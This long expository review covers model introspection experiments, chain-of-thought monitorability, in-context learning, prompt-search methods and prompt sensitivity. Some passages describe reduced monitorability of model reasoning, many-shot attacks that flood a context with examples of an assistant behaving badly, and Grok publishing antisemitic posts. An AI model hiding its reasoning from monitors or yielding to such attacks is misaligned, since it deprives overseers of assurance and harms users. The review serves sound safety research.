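Researchers rarely know what a model's activations represent, so it is difficult to check what the model reports about them. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026; first published by Anthropic in 2025) avoided this problem by adding a known concept to the activations. To get a vector for "dust", for example, Lindsey recorded the activations for "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average for the same request about other words. He then told a model that researchers might inject a thought into its network, asked whether it noticed one, and added the vector to its activations while it answered.

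Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the model gave a coherent answer, reported an injected thought and correctly identified it. The model also had to report the thought before writing the word for it, since otherwise it could have worked out the concept by reading its own output. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models, succeeded in about 20% of trials at the most effective layer and injection strength. It never claimed to notice an injected thought in 100 trials without an injection. The injections also did not make it more likely to answer "yes" to unrelated questions, so a general bias towards "yes" does not explain the result.

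Under these conditions, a positive report is good evidence that a concept was injected, but the lack of one is only weak evidence that none was. If researchers injected a concept in half of all trials, 44% of the trials without a successful report would still be ones with an injection (0.8 divided by 1.8). In one failed trial, Lindsey injected the concept "ocean", and the model denied noticing anything unusual but went on to remark that the ocean was calm.

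*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the experiment on large open models. The models could detect that something was wrong even when they could not reliably identify the concept, and their wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete words. Such a report may be useful as a warning, but it does not explain what went wrong.

Another of Lindsey's experiments shows that a model's later explanation can depend on its earlier activations, which Sarkar's argument assumes is impossible. Lindsey put the word "bread" into a model's reply where it did not belong, then asked whether the model had meant to write it. The model usually called it an accident. But if he also injected the concept of bread into the activations from before that word, the model tended to accept the word as intended. This explanation was still wrong, because Lindsey had supplied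 both the word and the apparent intention.

Lindsey warns that these abilities are highly unreliable and that the injections are unlike anything in ordinary use. The models also added details about how the injected thought felt, which he could not verify and which may be made up.

### Monitorability in 2026

Monitorability is the degree to which someone who reads a model's reasoning can detect behaviour that matters. It can be high even if the reasoning is incomplete, as in METR's experiment, but it may not last. Gizmodo notes that several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper that called chain-of-thought monitoring valuable but "fragile". In September 2026, OpenAI stated in its *Safety overview* that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

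OpenAI also considers Astra better aligned, meaning it more often behaves as its developers intend. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. If both statements are correct, OpenAI has become better at steering its models but has lost some of the assurance it got from reading their reasoning. That loss also makes the improvement harder to confirm, since Astra may have received fewer flags partly because its reasoning reveals less.

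Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass the text's vectors through the same layers repeatedly and so allow more computation before the model writes a token. METR's argument depends on a limit to how much a model can do without writing, and more loops would raise that limit. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further, until people could no longer read any of a model's reasoning. One of them, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, urged OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability.

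## How can text in the context steer a model whose workings are only partly known?

A developer who cannot read all of a model's reasoning can still change what the model does by changing the text in its context. The weights stay fixed, so the network is a fixed function from context to next-token probabilities, P(next token | context), and changing the context changes the function's input.

Suppose a system prompt contains "Answer in French" and a user asks when the shop opens. The model computes vectors for the words of the instruction in every layer. Attention carries information from those vectors to the position where the model computes the first token of its reply, which makes French words more probable. Once the model has written a French word, that word joins the context and makes the next French word more probable still.

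### Why plain language works as an input

Any text in the context would change the output of any network, even one with random weights, so an explanation of steering has to show why the words "Answer in French" push the output towards French in particular.

Much of this steering comes from pretraining. In ordinary text, earlier words often indicate what comes next. A list of foods follows the heading "Ingredients", and a letter that opens with "Dear Sir" continues differently from one that opens with "Hi Mum". A model predicts such text better if its activations carry information about these cues, so training favours weights that produce such activations. The mix of training texts also affects how a model uses context. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025) reports that giving rare cases more weight in training helps a model select the right task later,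 but makes it generalise worse if training data are limited.

A model trained only to predict text continues what it is given, which is not always what the user wants. Given the question "What is the capital of Spain?", it may write more quiz questions, because questions often come in lists. After instruction tuning, an answer is the most probable continuation of a question, and users can ask for what they want directly instead of writing the start of a document that would lead to it.

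### Examples as evidence about the task

In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021), Xie, Liang and colleagues proposed a more precise account of how examples in a prompt work. To predict the next word of a document, a model has to infer what kind of document it is. A short Wikipedia biography, for example, usually gives a name, then nationality, then occupation. If a prompt says that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, and then begins a sentence about Marie Curie, GPT-3 gives "Polish" the highest probability. On this account, the model has inferred from the two examples which pattern the text follows.

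Xie and colleagues call such a pattern a concept. If c stands for a possible concept, the model's prediction is

P(output | prompt) = Σ P(output | c, prompt) × P(c | prompt),

where the sum runs over all the concepts. The prediction is thus an average of what each concept would predict, weighted by how probable the concept is given the prompt. If the examples give nearly all of the probability to one concept, the model behaves as though someone had told it the task.

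A calculation with made-up numbers shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose the odds that a prompt calls for the intended task are 1 to 99 before any examples, and each example is three times as probable if the prompt calls for that task as if it doesn't. By Bayes' rule, each example multiplies the odds by 3.

| Examples | Odds | Probability of the intended task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 99 | 0.01 |
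| 2 | 9 to 99 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 27 to 99 | 0.21 |
| 4 | 81 to 99 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 243 to 99 | 0.71 |
| 8 | 6,561 to 99 | 0.99 |

The first example raises the probability by only 2 percentage points and the fifth raises it by 26, even though the fifth is no more informative. A developer who stopped after three examples might wrongly conclude that the model could not do the task. A clear instruction could also replace several examples. One that was 243 times as probable under the intended task as otherwise would count as much as five examples.

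Xie and colleagues proved that the model's predictions become optimal as the number of examples grows, but only for an idealised setting. They assumed that documents come from a mixture of hidden Markov models, which are simple random processes that move between unseen states and produce a token at each one. They also assumed that the language model fits these documents perfectly and that the intended task is among the concepts in its pretraining data. Real text is more complicated, real models fit it imperfectly, and a user may want something that no training document resembles.

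A list of examples is also odd text. In a biography, the word "German" rarely comes right before "Mahatma Gandhi". The proof therefore requires each example to reveal more about the task than this oddness obscures, a complication that the constant factor of 3 leaves out. In experiments on a small artificial dataset built to match the theory, networks learned from examples in the prompt. But larger networks did so better than smaller ones that had predicted the training text equally well, which a theory based only on the training text cannot explain.

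There is also evidence that language models are not strictly Bayesian. Suppose a Bayesian learner predicts the chance that a coin will land heads, makes up the result of that toss according to its prediction, and then predicts the next toss. If the order of the tosses carries no information, the second prediction must on average equal the first, because the learner cannot learn anything from data it invented. This is the martingale property, and *AutoElicit* (2024) cites evidence from 2024 that language models violate it. The Bayesian account is therefore better read as an approximate description of what models do than as the procedure they carry out.

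### What the examples convey

If examples mainly identify a task the model already knows, a few wrong answers should do little harm. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, found that even random answers lowered scores only slightly. They usually gave a model 16 examples, such as sentences labelled with their sentiment, and replaced the correct labels with labels chosen at random from the same set. They tested six models, each used in two ways, on up to 26 datasets. Nearly all of the 12 combinations scored 0 to 5 percentage points lower than with correct labels, and they generally still did better than with no examples.

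Other changes to the examples lowered scores more. Replacing the example sentences with sentences from an unrelated source reduced the scores of several of the combinations by 3–16 points. Using random English words as labels reduced scores by 5–16 points when the models predicted the label directly. So the examples helped mainly by showing the kind of text to expect, the possible answers and their format, and very little by showing which answer went with which sentence.

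Later work showed that this depends on the model and the set-up. *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) found that the effect of correct labels varied with model size and the wordiness of the prompt template. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), Wei and colleagues reversed the labels, marking positive examples negative and vice versa, but still scored the answers by the original meanings. The reversal mostly did not affect small models' answers. The accuracy of one large model, text-davinci-002, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, so it usually gave the reversed label. If it had followed the reversal perfectly, it would have scored 9.7%.

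Wei and colleagues compared Google's PaLM models with instruction-tuned versions. The tuned models were better at learning arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar" from examples, but worse at following reversed ones. When all the labels were reversed, an untuned model's accuracy could fall to 31% because it followed them, while the tuned models never fell below chance. Training that makes plain instructions work better can therefore make a model rely more on the usual meanings of words. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) showed that further training can undo some of this effect on some datasets.

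Results for small models still conflict. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on film reviews with eight examples. It scored 92.5% when the labels were correct and 47.4% when they were reversed, so it neither kept the labels' old meanings nor adopted the new ones. But *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) found that all of its models, including some with little more than a billion parameters, learned reversed labels on certain tasks. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) attributes such contradictions to how sensitive these experiments are to their settings. Models also give more weight to labels closer to the question, according to *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023).

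Wrong labels can reduce accuracy far more when they are all the same. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave six models of up to 8 billion parameters eight short descriptions of animals, all labelled "cat", and then described a dog. The models chose "dog" over "cat" at most 12% of the time, compared with 51–86% when half the examples were labelled "cat" and half "dog". For one model, accuracy was 42% when seven of the eight labels were "cat" and zero when all eight were.

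Liu acknowledges that a Bayesian learner might treat eight identical labels as strong evidence that the task is always to answer "cat". He therefore tried labels drawn from five meaningless words, such as "foo" and "vex". The models gave those five words a combined probability of 42–67% and gave "dog" less than 0.2%. Liu argues that a Bayesian learner would have dismissed such varied labels as uninformative. But it might also have inferred that the answer always comes from a list of five strange words. The experiment refutes the Bayesian account only if we know which concepts the model has, and because that is difficult to find out, the account is hard to refute.

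### Copying a pattern with two attention heads

Researchers can explain one simple kind of in-context learning in terms of the network's parts. An attention step consists of several heads, which draw on earlier tokens independently of one another. Some heads, which *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) calls induction heads, continue a sequence that has occurred before in the context. According to *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024), this mechanism needs two heads in different layers.

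Suppose the context is "red 7 blue 4 red" and each word or number is one token. The head in the earlier layer adds information to each token's vector about the token just before it:

| Position | Token | Information added about the previous token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | red | none |
| 2 | 7 | red |
| 3 | blue | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | blue |
| 5 | red | 4 |

The model now has to predict the sixth token. The current token, at position 5, is "red", so the induction head attends to position 2, where the added information matches "red". It copies the token at that position, which raises the score of "7". The induction head has to be in a later layer than the first head because it uses the information the first head added.

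This procedure works for pairs that never occurred in training, since the heads do not need a learned link between "red" and 7. It may also explain how a model can correctly use a new name or an invented code a few lines after the prompt introduces it.

*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested whether models depend on these heads by setting the heads' output to zero. On artificial sequences, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters did no better than chance without them, and a 3-billion-parameter model did much worse. Removing the same number of other heads made little difference. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) found that the weights behind the mechanism have a relatively simple structure in a two-layer network.

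It is less certain how much of in-context learning these heads explain. Translating a word or naming a country's capital takes more than copying, and the explanation leaves out the feed-forward steps.

### A vector that stands for the task

For tasks like these, researchers have found that a model condenses the examples into a vector, called a task vector or function vector, at particular layers. After a list of countries and their capitals, for example, this vector would represent something like "give the capital" rather than any one country. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) traced the vectors to a set of attention heads that mostly attend to the answers in the examples. Some of these are induction heads, but others don't show the induction pattern on random repeated sequences. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) likewise treats induction heads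 and function vector heads as distinct but correlated.

A task vector looks much like the single internal result that the Bayesian account requires, representing the task the examples imply. This resemblance does not prove that the network computes the vector by weighing probabilities.

Liu's experiments on cats and dogs partly show how examples can override an answer the model has already computed. He applied the final step of a small Llama model to its intermediate vectors to see which answer scored higher at each layer. In the middle layers, "dog" beat "cat" nearly every time, even after eight "cat" labels. The upper layers then reversed this. In another model, Pythia-1B, Liu copied the attention activations of three layers from a run with correct labels into a run where every label was the same. The probability of "dog" rose from 0.048 to 0.431, close to the 0.443 in the run with correct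 labels. So misleading examples act largely through a few places in the network, at least in this small model.

### One formula for examples and activation steering

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) uses the Bayesian account to predict how a model's behaviour changes with the number of examples in its context. It combines this with activation steering, which changes the model's activations directly while it runs. The steering vector is the average of the activations for prompts that fit a chosen trait, minus the average for prompts that do not.

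They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whether it would say certain statements, such as "I'll do whatever it takes to get what I want". Before each question they placed up to 128 earlier exchanges in which the assistant had answered like a person with some trait, for instance psychopathy. They then measured the probability that the model's own answer would fit the trait. Their formula for the logarithm of the odds is

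log odds = b + a·m + γN^(1−α).

Here N is the number of examples and m is the strength of the steering. The constant b is the starting point with no examples and no steering, a measures how strongly steering acts, and γ and α describe how much the examples contribute. If α is above zero, each further example adds less than the one before.

The earlier calculation is a special case. With no steering, b = log(1/99), or about −4.6. Each example adds log 3, so γ is about 1.1 and α = 0. The log odds pass zero, where both possibilities are equally likely, between the fourth and fifth examples.

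With other invented values, b = −6, a = 2, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the last term is the square root of N. The model then reaches even odds after 36 examples without steering, 16 with steering of m = 1, and 64 with steering in the opposite direction, m = −1. On this view, steering shifts the starting point from which examples add evidence.

Bigelow and colleagues fitted the formula's four constants for each trait to part of their data and predicted the results at steering strengths they had left out. Across five traits, the predictions correlated with the model's actual probabilities at 0.98 on average. The formula also accurately predicted how many examples the model needed before it became more likely to show the trait than not. Such predictions could help forecast a known type of attack, in which someone fills a long prompt with examples of an assistant behaving badly until the model does the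 same.

Such a forecast makes the model's behaviour more predictable without explaining how the network adds up evidence. "Belief" here means a probability and does not imply that the model believes anything. The researchers fitted the formula to averages over many prompts, so it may be wrong about any single one. They tested models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and considered only whether a trait was present or absent. Very strong steering broke the pattern, and in some models steering had no clear effect. To predict a new trait, someone would first have to run the model many times to find the formula's constants for that trait.

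### Which outputs can a short prompt reach?

All of these experiments use prompts that mean something to a person. In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) also allowed meaningless prompts, and asked which outputs a short prompt can produce. They borrowed the idea of a reachable set from control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with steering machines such as aircraft. An output token is reachable from a given text within k tokens if placing some prompt of at most k tokens before the text makes that token the model's most probable continuation.

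The researchers took passages from Wikipedia and looked for prompts of up to ten tokens for three models with published weights, the largest of which had 40 billion parameters. There are far too many such prompts to try them all, even for Falcon-7b, one of the smaller models. For prompts of four or more tokens, they used greedy coordinate gradient. This algorithm uses the weights to calculate which single-token replacements look likely to make the target more probable, tries a number of them, keeps the best, and repeats.

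| Target token | Share of cases with a successful prompt |
|---|---|
| The actual next token in the Wikipedia text | At least 97% |
| One of the 75 tokens the model already considered most likely | At least 85% |
| A token from anywhere in the model's ranking (Falcon-7b only) | 46% |

The first two targets are fairly easy, since a model often already gives them substantial probability. For the third, most tokens in the ranking are absurd continuations of the passage, yet the algorithm could make nearly half of the targets the top choice. Some of the least likely tokens needed a prompt of no more than four tokens. Among the tokens the algorithm could make the top choice, original rank barely predicted how long the prompt had to be.

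When the algorithm failed, a suitable prompt may still have existed, so the figures are minimum estimates. Bhargava and colleagues also proved an upper limit on what a prompt can do to the output of a single attention layer. Take the output the layer would produce from the fixed text alone. If the part of it pointing away from the desired output is larger than kγ, no prompt of k tokens can correct it. Here γ depends on the fixed text, the layer's weights and the largest vectors allowed in the prompt. Because kγ grows with k, the theorem rules out less for longer prompts. It gives a guarantee without any trials, but it does not cover a full model, which has many attention layers with other steps in between.

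The experiments also concern only one token at a time, and making a model write "yes" next is much easier than making it write a sound contract. The searches required white-box access, because the algorithm used the weights to decide which tokens to try, but they did not require knowing what any neuron or feature meant.

### Letting a model revise its own instructions

A search can also do without the weights. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, describe one that needs only a model's text, a set of practice tasks and a way of scoring the results. It keeps a pool of candidate prompts, starting with a simple one, and works in a loop:

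1. It picks a prompt from the pool and runs it on a few practice tasks.
2. It collects the model's reasoning, the scores and any written feedback, such as an error message from a program.
3. A language model reads all this, diagnoses what went wrong and writes a new version of the instructions.
4. The search runs the new version on the same tasks. If the score has improved, the new prompt joins the pool and the search also scores it on a separate set of tasks.
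5. When the budget for trials runs out, the search returns the prompt with the best average on the separate set.

In the first step, the search chooses among the prompts that do best on at least one task, and is more likely to pick those that lead on many. On four benchmarks this raised the average score by 12.4 points. Always revising the best prompt so far raised it by 6.1 points, because the search soon got stuck on one approach.

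One of the prompts was for a system that answers questions by searching twice. The original was a single line with an instruction to write a second search query based on the question and a summary of the first result. The revised version included an explanation that the first search often covers only one part of the question. If the summary gave the population of a small parish but the question was about the whole region, the model should search for the region. With revised prompts, GPT-4.1 Mini's score on this benchmark rose from 38 to 69.

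The prompt search raised the average score of GPT-4.1 Mini, a closed model, from 53.0 to 65.2 across six benchmarks, and that of Qwen3 8B, an open model, from 45.2 to 54.9. Agrawal and colleagues also trained Qwen's weights with a reinforcement-learning method called GRPO, which raised its average to 48.9 after 24,000 runs per benchmark. The prompt search used between about 1,800 and 7,100 runs. However, GRPO scored 38 on a set of competition mathematics problems, while the best prompt scored only 32. Prompts developed on Qwen also raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average to 62.0, so many of the improvements were not specific to one model.

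People can read these prompts and often see why the advice is good, but this explains the task better than it explains the model. Agrawal and colleagues showed how large that difference can be by reversing the goal and searching for instructions that would make GPT-5 Mini do worse on the mathematics problems without giving it false information about the task. The most harmful prompt they found added trivia, including that honey never spoils and that dolphins sleep with one eye open. Accuracy fell from 76% to 10%, and most answers ended with the placeholder from the formatting instructions instead of the number. The researchers could describe this mistake, but they could not say what in the network connected it with the trivia.

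### Steering without an explanation

Ashby's experimenter could control a sealed box by recording which inputs led to which outputs. A prompt search works similarly but doesn't need a complete record, because each trial only has to help find a better prompt. This counts heavily against the premise that nobody can steer an opaque system, because someone may find a prompt that produces a given output even if nobody knows why it works.

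Prompts can steer a model despite each kind of opacity. GEPA steered a closed model, whose weights its users could not see. Mechanistic opacity did not prevent the search by Bhargava and colleagues, which used the weights but no explanation of how they work. Neither search had to predict a model's response to a new prompt, because it could run the prompt and observe the response.

Trial and error needs a reliable way to recognise success. A developer can easily check whether the next token is the desired one or whether a mathematical answer is right. If a company wants a model to give honest advice about a question that its own experts cannot answer, it has no such check, and it may end up choosing prompts that merely make the advice sound honest. The trials must also use few resources and do no harm. A developer looking for a better prompt can tolerate thousands of failed search queries,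 but not thousands of wrong doses given to patients.

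## How reliably do prompts and context control current models?

A developer who finds a good prompt by trial and error does not know whether it will still work when a user makes a typing mistake or a colleague tidies the layout. Early experiments suggested that changes this small could stop a prompt from working. The best models now tolerate most of them, but they still fail to follow some simple instructions, and rewording an instruction can change whether they follow it.

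### Layout and order

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, changed only the layout of prompts, for example by putting the heading "Passage:" in capitals or replacing a space with a line break. For each of 53 classification tasks, they tried ten layouts and subtracted the lowest accuracy from the highest. The median difference was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest, for Meta's LLaMA-2-13B, was 76. Using larger models, adding more examples to the prompt and instruction tuning did not remove the effect.

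A layout that worked well for one model often did not work well for another, so no single layout was a good choice for everyone. This also makes it hard to say which model is better. If either LLaMA-2-13B or the larger LLaMA-2-70B beat the other by at least 2 points in one layout, there was a 14% chance that the losing model would win by at least 2 points in another.

Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, had earlier changed only the order of the examples in the prompt. When the task was to judge whether a text was positive or negative, some of the 24 possible orders of four examples gave more than 85% accuracy and others about 50%, no better than guessing. The same order scored 88.7% with GPT-2 XL and 51.6% with the next smaller GPT-2. Most of the bad orders made the model give one answer far too often. Correcting for this raised accuracy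 a lot, but the order still mattered.

The largest GPT-3 model was much steadier on that task, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, but its standard deviation was 7.3 points on a test of telling subjective sentences from objective ones. The problem persists in later models. *Order Matters* (2025) found that order had a significant effect and that universally good orders were hard to find.

### Errors in the scoring

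*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues that much of the reported sensitivity comes from how researchers score the answers. In multiple-choice tests, researchers often compare the probabilities the model gives to A, B, C and D as its next token, and count the most probable letter as its answer.

Scoring a model by the probabilities it gives to answer letters can make a change in the form of its answer look like a change in knowledge. In an invented example, the correct answer is B. With one prompt, the model gives "B" a probability of 0.8 and "A" 0.1, so the scorer marks it correct. With another prompt, the model is about to write the full sentence "The answer is B", so it gives "The" a probability of 0.97, "A" 0.004 and "B" 0.003. The scorer compares only the letters, so it marks the model wrong.

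Hua and colleagues tested seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 prompt templates for each. When they scored answers by comparing the probabilities of the answer letters, Google's Gemma-2 got between 25% and 90% on a set of science questions across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another language model checked the full answers instead, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. People who marked a sample of the answers largely agreed with that model.

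Sclar and colleagues had mainly ranked answers by probability, so the same error may have inflated their figure of 76 points. But Hua and colleagues tested newer models, so their results don't show how much of that figure came from the error. Sclar and colleagues also measured the gap between the best and worst layouts, which can only grow as researchers try more layouts, whereas Hua and colleagues used the standard deviation, which describes how much a typical layout matters.

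A steady average can also hide changes in individual answers, as when a new prompt corrects five answers and spoils five others. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, the human markers found that only 52% of the sampled questions had the same result, right or wrong, under all 12 templates. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) found that, in four models, 54% of the variability on individual examples came from the combination of a particular phrasing with a particular example. The same phrasing was rarely the best or the worst for every example. The average may be enough for a company choosing between two models, but not for someone relying on the answer to a single medical question.

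### Newer models

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) scored the answers that models generated, which avoids the problem with letter probabilities. It altered the questions in six multiple-choice benchmarks without changing the correct answers. The table gives the average drop in accuracy, in percentage points, for the most harmful change of each type.

| Change to the prompt | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5, minimal reasoning | Llama 3.1 8B |
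|---|---|---|---|
| Typing errors, split or merged words, extra spaces | 6.5 | 9.3 | 9.4 |
| Special characters at the start or end | 1.9 | 0.8 | 21.6 |
| Added persona, emotional phrase or explanation | 1.6 | 4.8 | 14.8 |
| Paraphrase | 0.4 | 5.7 | 0.0 |

The two commercial models were much less sensitive to stray characters than the small Llama model was, but typing errors still reduced their accuracy. Paraphrasing hardly affected Claude Opus 4.5, but GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and Romanou and colleagues point out that its standardised language may be easier for a model than human writing. GPT-5 might have done better with more time to reason.

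They also separated the effect of the prompt from the difficulty of the question. Let Y be 1 if an answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, D the question and P the version of the prompt. The variance of Y then has two parts:

Var(Y) = Var_D(E_P[Y | D]) + E_D[Var_P(Y | D)].

The first part measures how much the questions differ in difficulty, and the second measures how much the result for the same question changes between prompts. Suppose a model answers one of two test questions correctly under every prompt and the other under none. Its accuracy is 50%, the first part is 0.25 and the second is zero. If it instead answers each question correctly under half of the prompts, its accuracy is still 50%, but the first part is zero and the second is 0.25. For some models, the second part accounted for up to half of the variance. The researchers ran each prompt only once, so this share may include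 some chance variation between runs.

In other tests, changing the prompt made very little difference. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), GPT-5 scored between 98.6% and 98.8% on 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test with no special prompt, an expert persona or a fixed format. Claude Opus 4 scored between 97.8% and 98.0%. But the test was easy for both models, which left little room for differences. A model that scores 98% under two prompts can get different results on at most 4% of the questions.

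*An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) tests whether models answer consistently, regardless of whether the answers are correct. The researchers asked 20 factual questions with and without irrelevant cues, such as a system prompt about a safety evaluation, and collected 60 answers to each question. Every leading model kept to one position on at least 17 of the 20 questions, and half did so on all 20. Models that were further trained on narrow datasets were substantially less consistent.

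A leading model can still fail because of a prompt's format. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 scored between 36% and 67% on five legal classification tasks with a prompt containing worked examples, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 each scored over 87% on all five. On one task, about half of the correct answers were "yes", but GPT-5.4 answered "yes" 98.7% of the time with this prompt and 45.5% of the time with a simpler one. Lu and colleagues found the same kind of bias toward one answer in GPT-2 and GPT-3. A developer who had tested only the prompt with worked examples would have wrongly concluded that the model could not do the task.

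### Following an instruction exactly

In these tests, the prompt affected whether a model gave the right answer. Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, tested whether models followed an instruction about length. They gave models 100 short requests, each with a limit of exactly 5, 8, 10 or 12 words, and worded the limit in several ways. A program counted the words, so scoring required no judgement. The table gives the results for 11 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, for a limit of N words.

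| Instruction | Replies of exactly the right length |
|---|---|
| Answer using exactly N words. | 49.5% |
| Do not fail to answer using exactly N words. | 50.1% |
| Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly N words. | 46.9% |
| Do not use more or fewer than N words. | 39.0% |
| Avoid using any number of words other than N. | 28.9% |

The double negative in the second row did as well as the plain instruction, so the results do not support the conclusion that models have trouble with negative instructions. Zhan and colleagues also tried positive instructions with different sentence structures on nine of the models. The plain instruction succeeded 54.9% of the time, while "The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N" succeeded only 36.7% of the time. People who read the instructions agreed about what they required.

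The models usually came close, missing by an average of 0.7 words with the plain instruction and 3 words with the least successful one in the table. That may be good enough for a summary, but not for a form that rejects long entries. GPT-5.5 ran with its reasoning switched off and might have done better if it could have counted the words in a draft.

A system prompt usually contains many instructions, so small failure rates add up. If a model follows each of ten instructions 95% of the time and the failures are independent, it follows all ten in only 60% of its replies (0.95 to the tenth power). But failures may cluster in the same replies, or one instruction may interfere with another, so developers need to test the whole prompt as well as each instruction. The kind of instruction matters too. Zhan and colleagues note that IFBench, a 2025 benchmark, tests how well models follow unfamiliar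 kinds of checkable instructions.

The position of an instruction can also matter. In the test with nine models, the sentence that put the number at the end did 18 points worse than the plain instruction, although both were a single short sentence. *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier studies of long contexts found that irrelevant text can distract models and that models do not use information reliably when its position changes. The formula that Bigelow and colleagues fitted suggests that a long context can also weaken an instruction when many earlier exchanges contradict it, because together they may outweigh it.

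### Conflicting instructions

A system prompt and a user's message sometimes conflict. For example, a bank's system prompt may restrict a chatbot to questions about accounts, and a customer may ask it for help with a poem. Developers train models to give the system prompt priority, an ordering that researchers call the instruction hierarchy.

*IH-Benchmark* (2026) tests how well models keep to this order. Claude Opus 4.7's scores ranged from 95.3 to 100 out of 100, and those of GPT-5.4, in the setting tested, from 67.8 to 99.0. An overall score could be misleading because a model may be dependable in one kind of conflict and much less so in another. The older Claude Opus 4.5 had a much lower minimum score than Opus 4.7, at 83.9, but it scored 100 on several measures where Opus 4.7 fell slightly short.

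Some people deliberately write messages to make a model disregard its instructions, so its failure rate with ordinary users may understate the risk.

### Measuring what each part of a prompt does

If developers knew how much each sentence in a prompt contributed, they could predict the effect of a change without testing every combination. Lauziere, Daugherty and Kushner (2026), in *A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance*, tried to measure this for a simple question, "3+2=". They placed one of seven instructions, or none, before the question, along with any subset of ten worked sums, five correct and five wrong. They ran all 8,192 possible prompts (8 × 2^10) on two open models.

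For each prompt, they divided the probability that the next token was "5" by its probability after the bare question. They then fitted the equation

y = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + β₁₇x₁₇ + e.

Here y is the score, each x is 1 if the prompt contains a particular sentence or sum and 0 if it does not, and e is the error. Each β after the first estimates how much that component adds to the score on average. Some of the estimates were:

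| Text in the prompt | Mistral-7B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|
| Pretend you're a math expert. | +0.045 | −3.057 |
| Ignore what I say next. | +0.069 | −2.929 |
| 1+4=5 | +0.111 | +0.343 |
| 1+3=2 | −0.450 | −0.745 |
| 2+2=3 | −0.586 | −0.144 |

Wrong sums lowered both models' scores, as expected. More surprisingly, telling GPT-OSS-20B to pretend to be an expert lowered its score about as much as telling it to ignore the question. This may be because the score counts only the next token. If a conversational instruction makes the model begin with a sentence, the score falls even if the correct answer, "5", comes later. That would be the same fault that Hua and colleagues found in other tests.

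The equation accounted for 72% of the variation in Mistral's scores and 76% in GPT-OSS's, but it can be badly wrong about a single prompt. For GPT-OSS, it predicts a score of 3.324 (β₀) for the bare question, whose actual score is 1 by definition. It therefore predicts a 73% chance of "5", where the measured chance was 22%. For a prompt with all five correct sums and nothing else, it predicts a chance of 103%. These errors occur because the equation assumes that each component has the same effect whatever else the prompt contains. Adding terms for combinations of sums improved the fit, and some of these terms showed that two wrong sums did less harm together than their separate effects would suggest.

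Kim and colleagues measured the direction in which a prompt shifts a model's answers. In one experiment, three small models classified pairs of sentences by whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Each model classified every pair four times, with one neutral prompt and three that each drew attention to one of the possible relations. Changing the prompt changed SmolLM2-1.7B's answer for 57.0% of the pairs, Mistral-7B's for 35.0% and Qwen3-4B's for 24.4%.

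The changes mostly went in the direction a person would predict. Qwen found 80.7% of the real contradictions under the neutral prompt, 97.0% when the prompt drew attention to contradictions, and 69.3% when the prompt drew attention to sentences that follow from each other.

In another experiment, the models checked claims against evidence. Asking Mistral to focus on evidence against a claim raised the share of refuted claims it identified from 10.8% to 29.9%. But the share of supported claims it recognised fell from 70.7% to 37.7%, so the prompt made the model more likely to judge against claims in general without making it better at distinguishing supported claims from refuted ones. On questions that required facts from several places, describing the type of question to the models made almost no difference.

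These experiments used only a few handwritten prompts. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of an instruction's meaning from that of its wording. The word-count results suggest that wording could matter a good deal.

### Grok's antisemitic posts

In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, published a series of antisemitic posts on X. Musk said the model had been "too eager to please and easy to manipulate", according to Full Fact's *How to stop AI chatbots going rogue* (2025). Others blamed the hateful material in its training data.

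Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, considers both explanations too simple. It attributes Grok's tone to the people who told the chatbot to be more provocative. It also argues that such instructions are very hard to test, because no engineer can consider every possible input.

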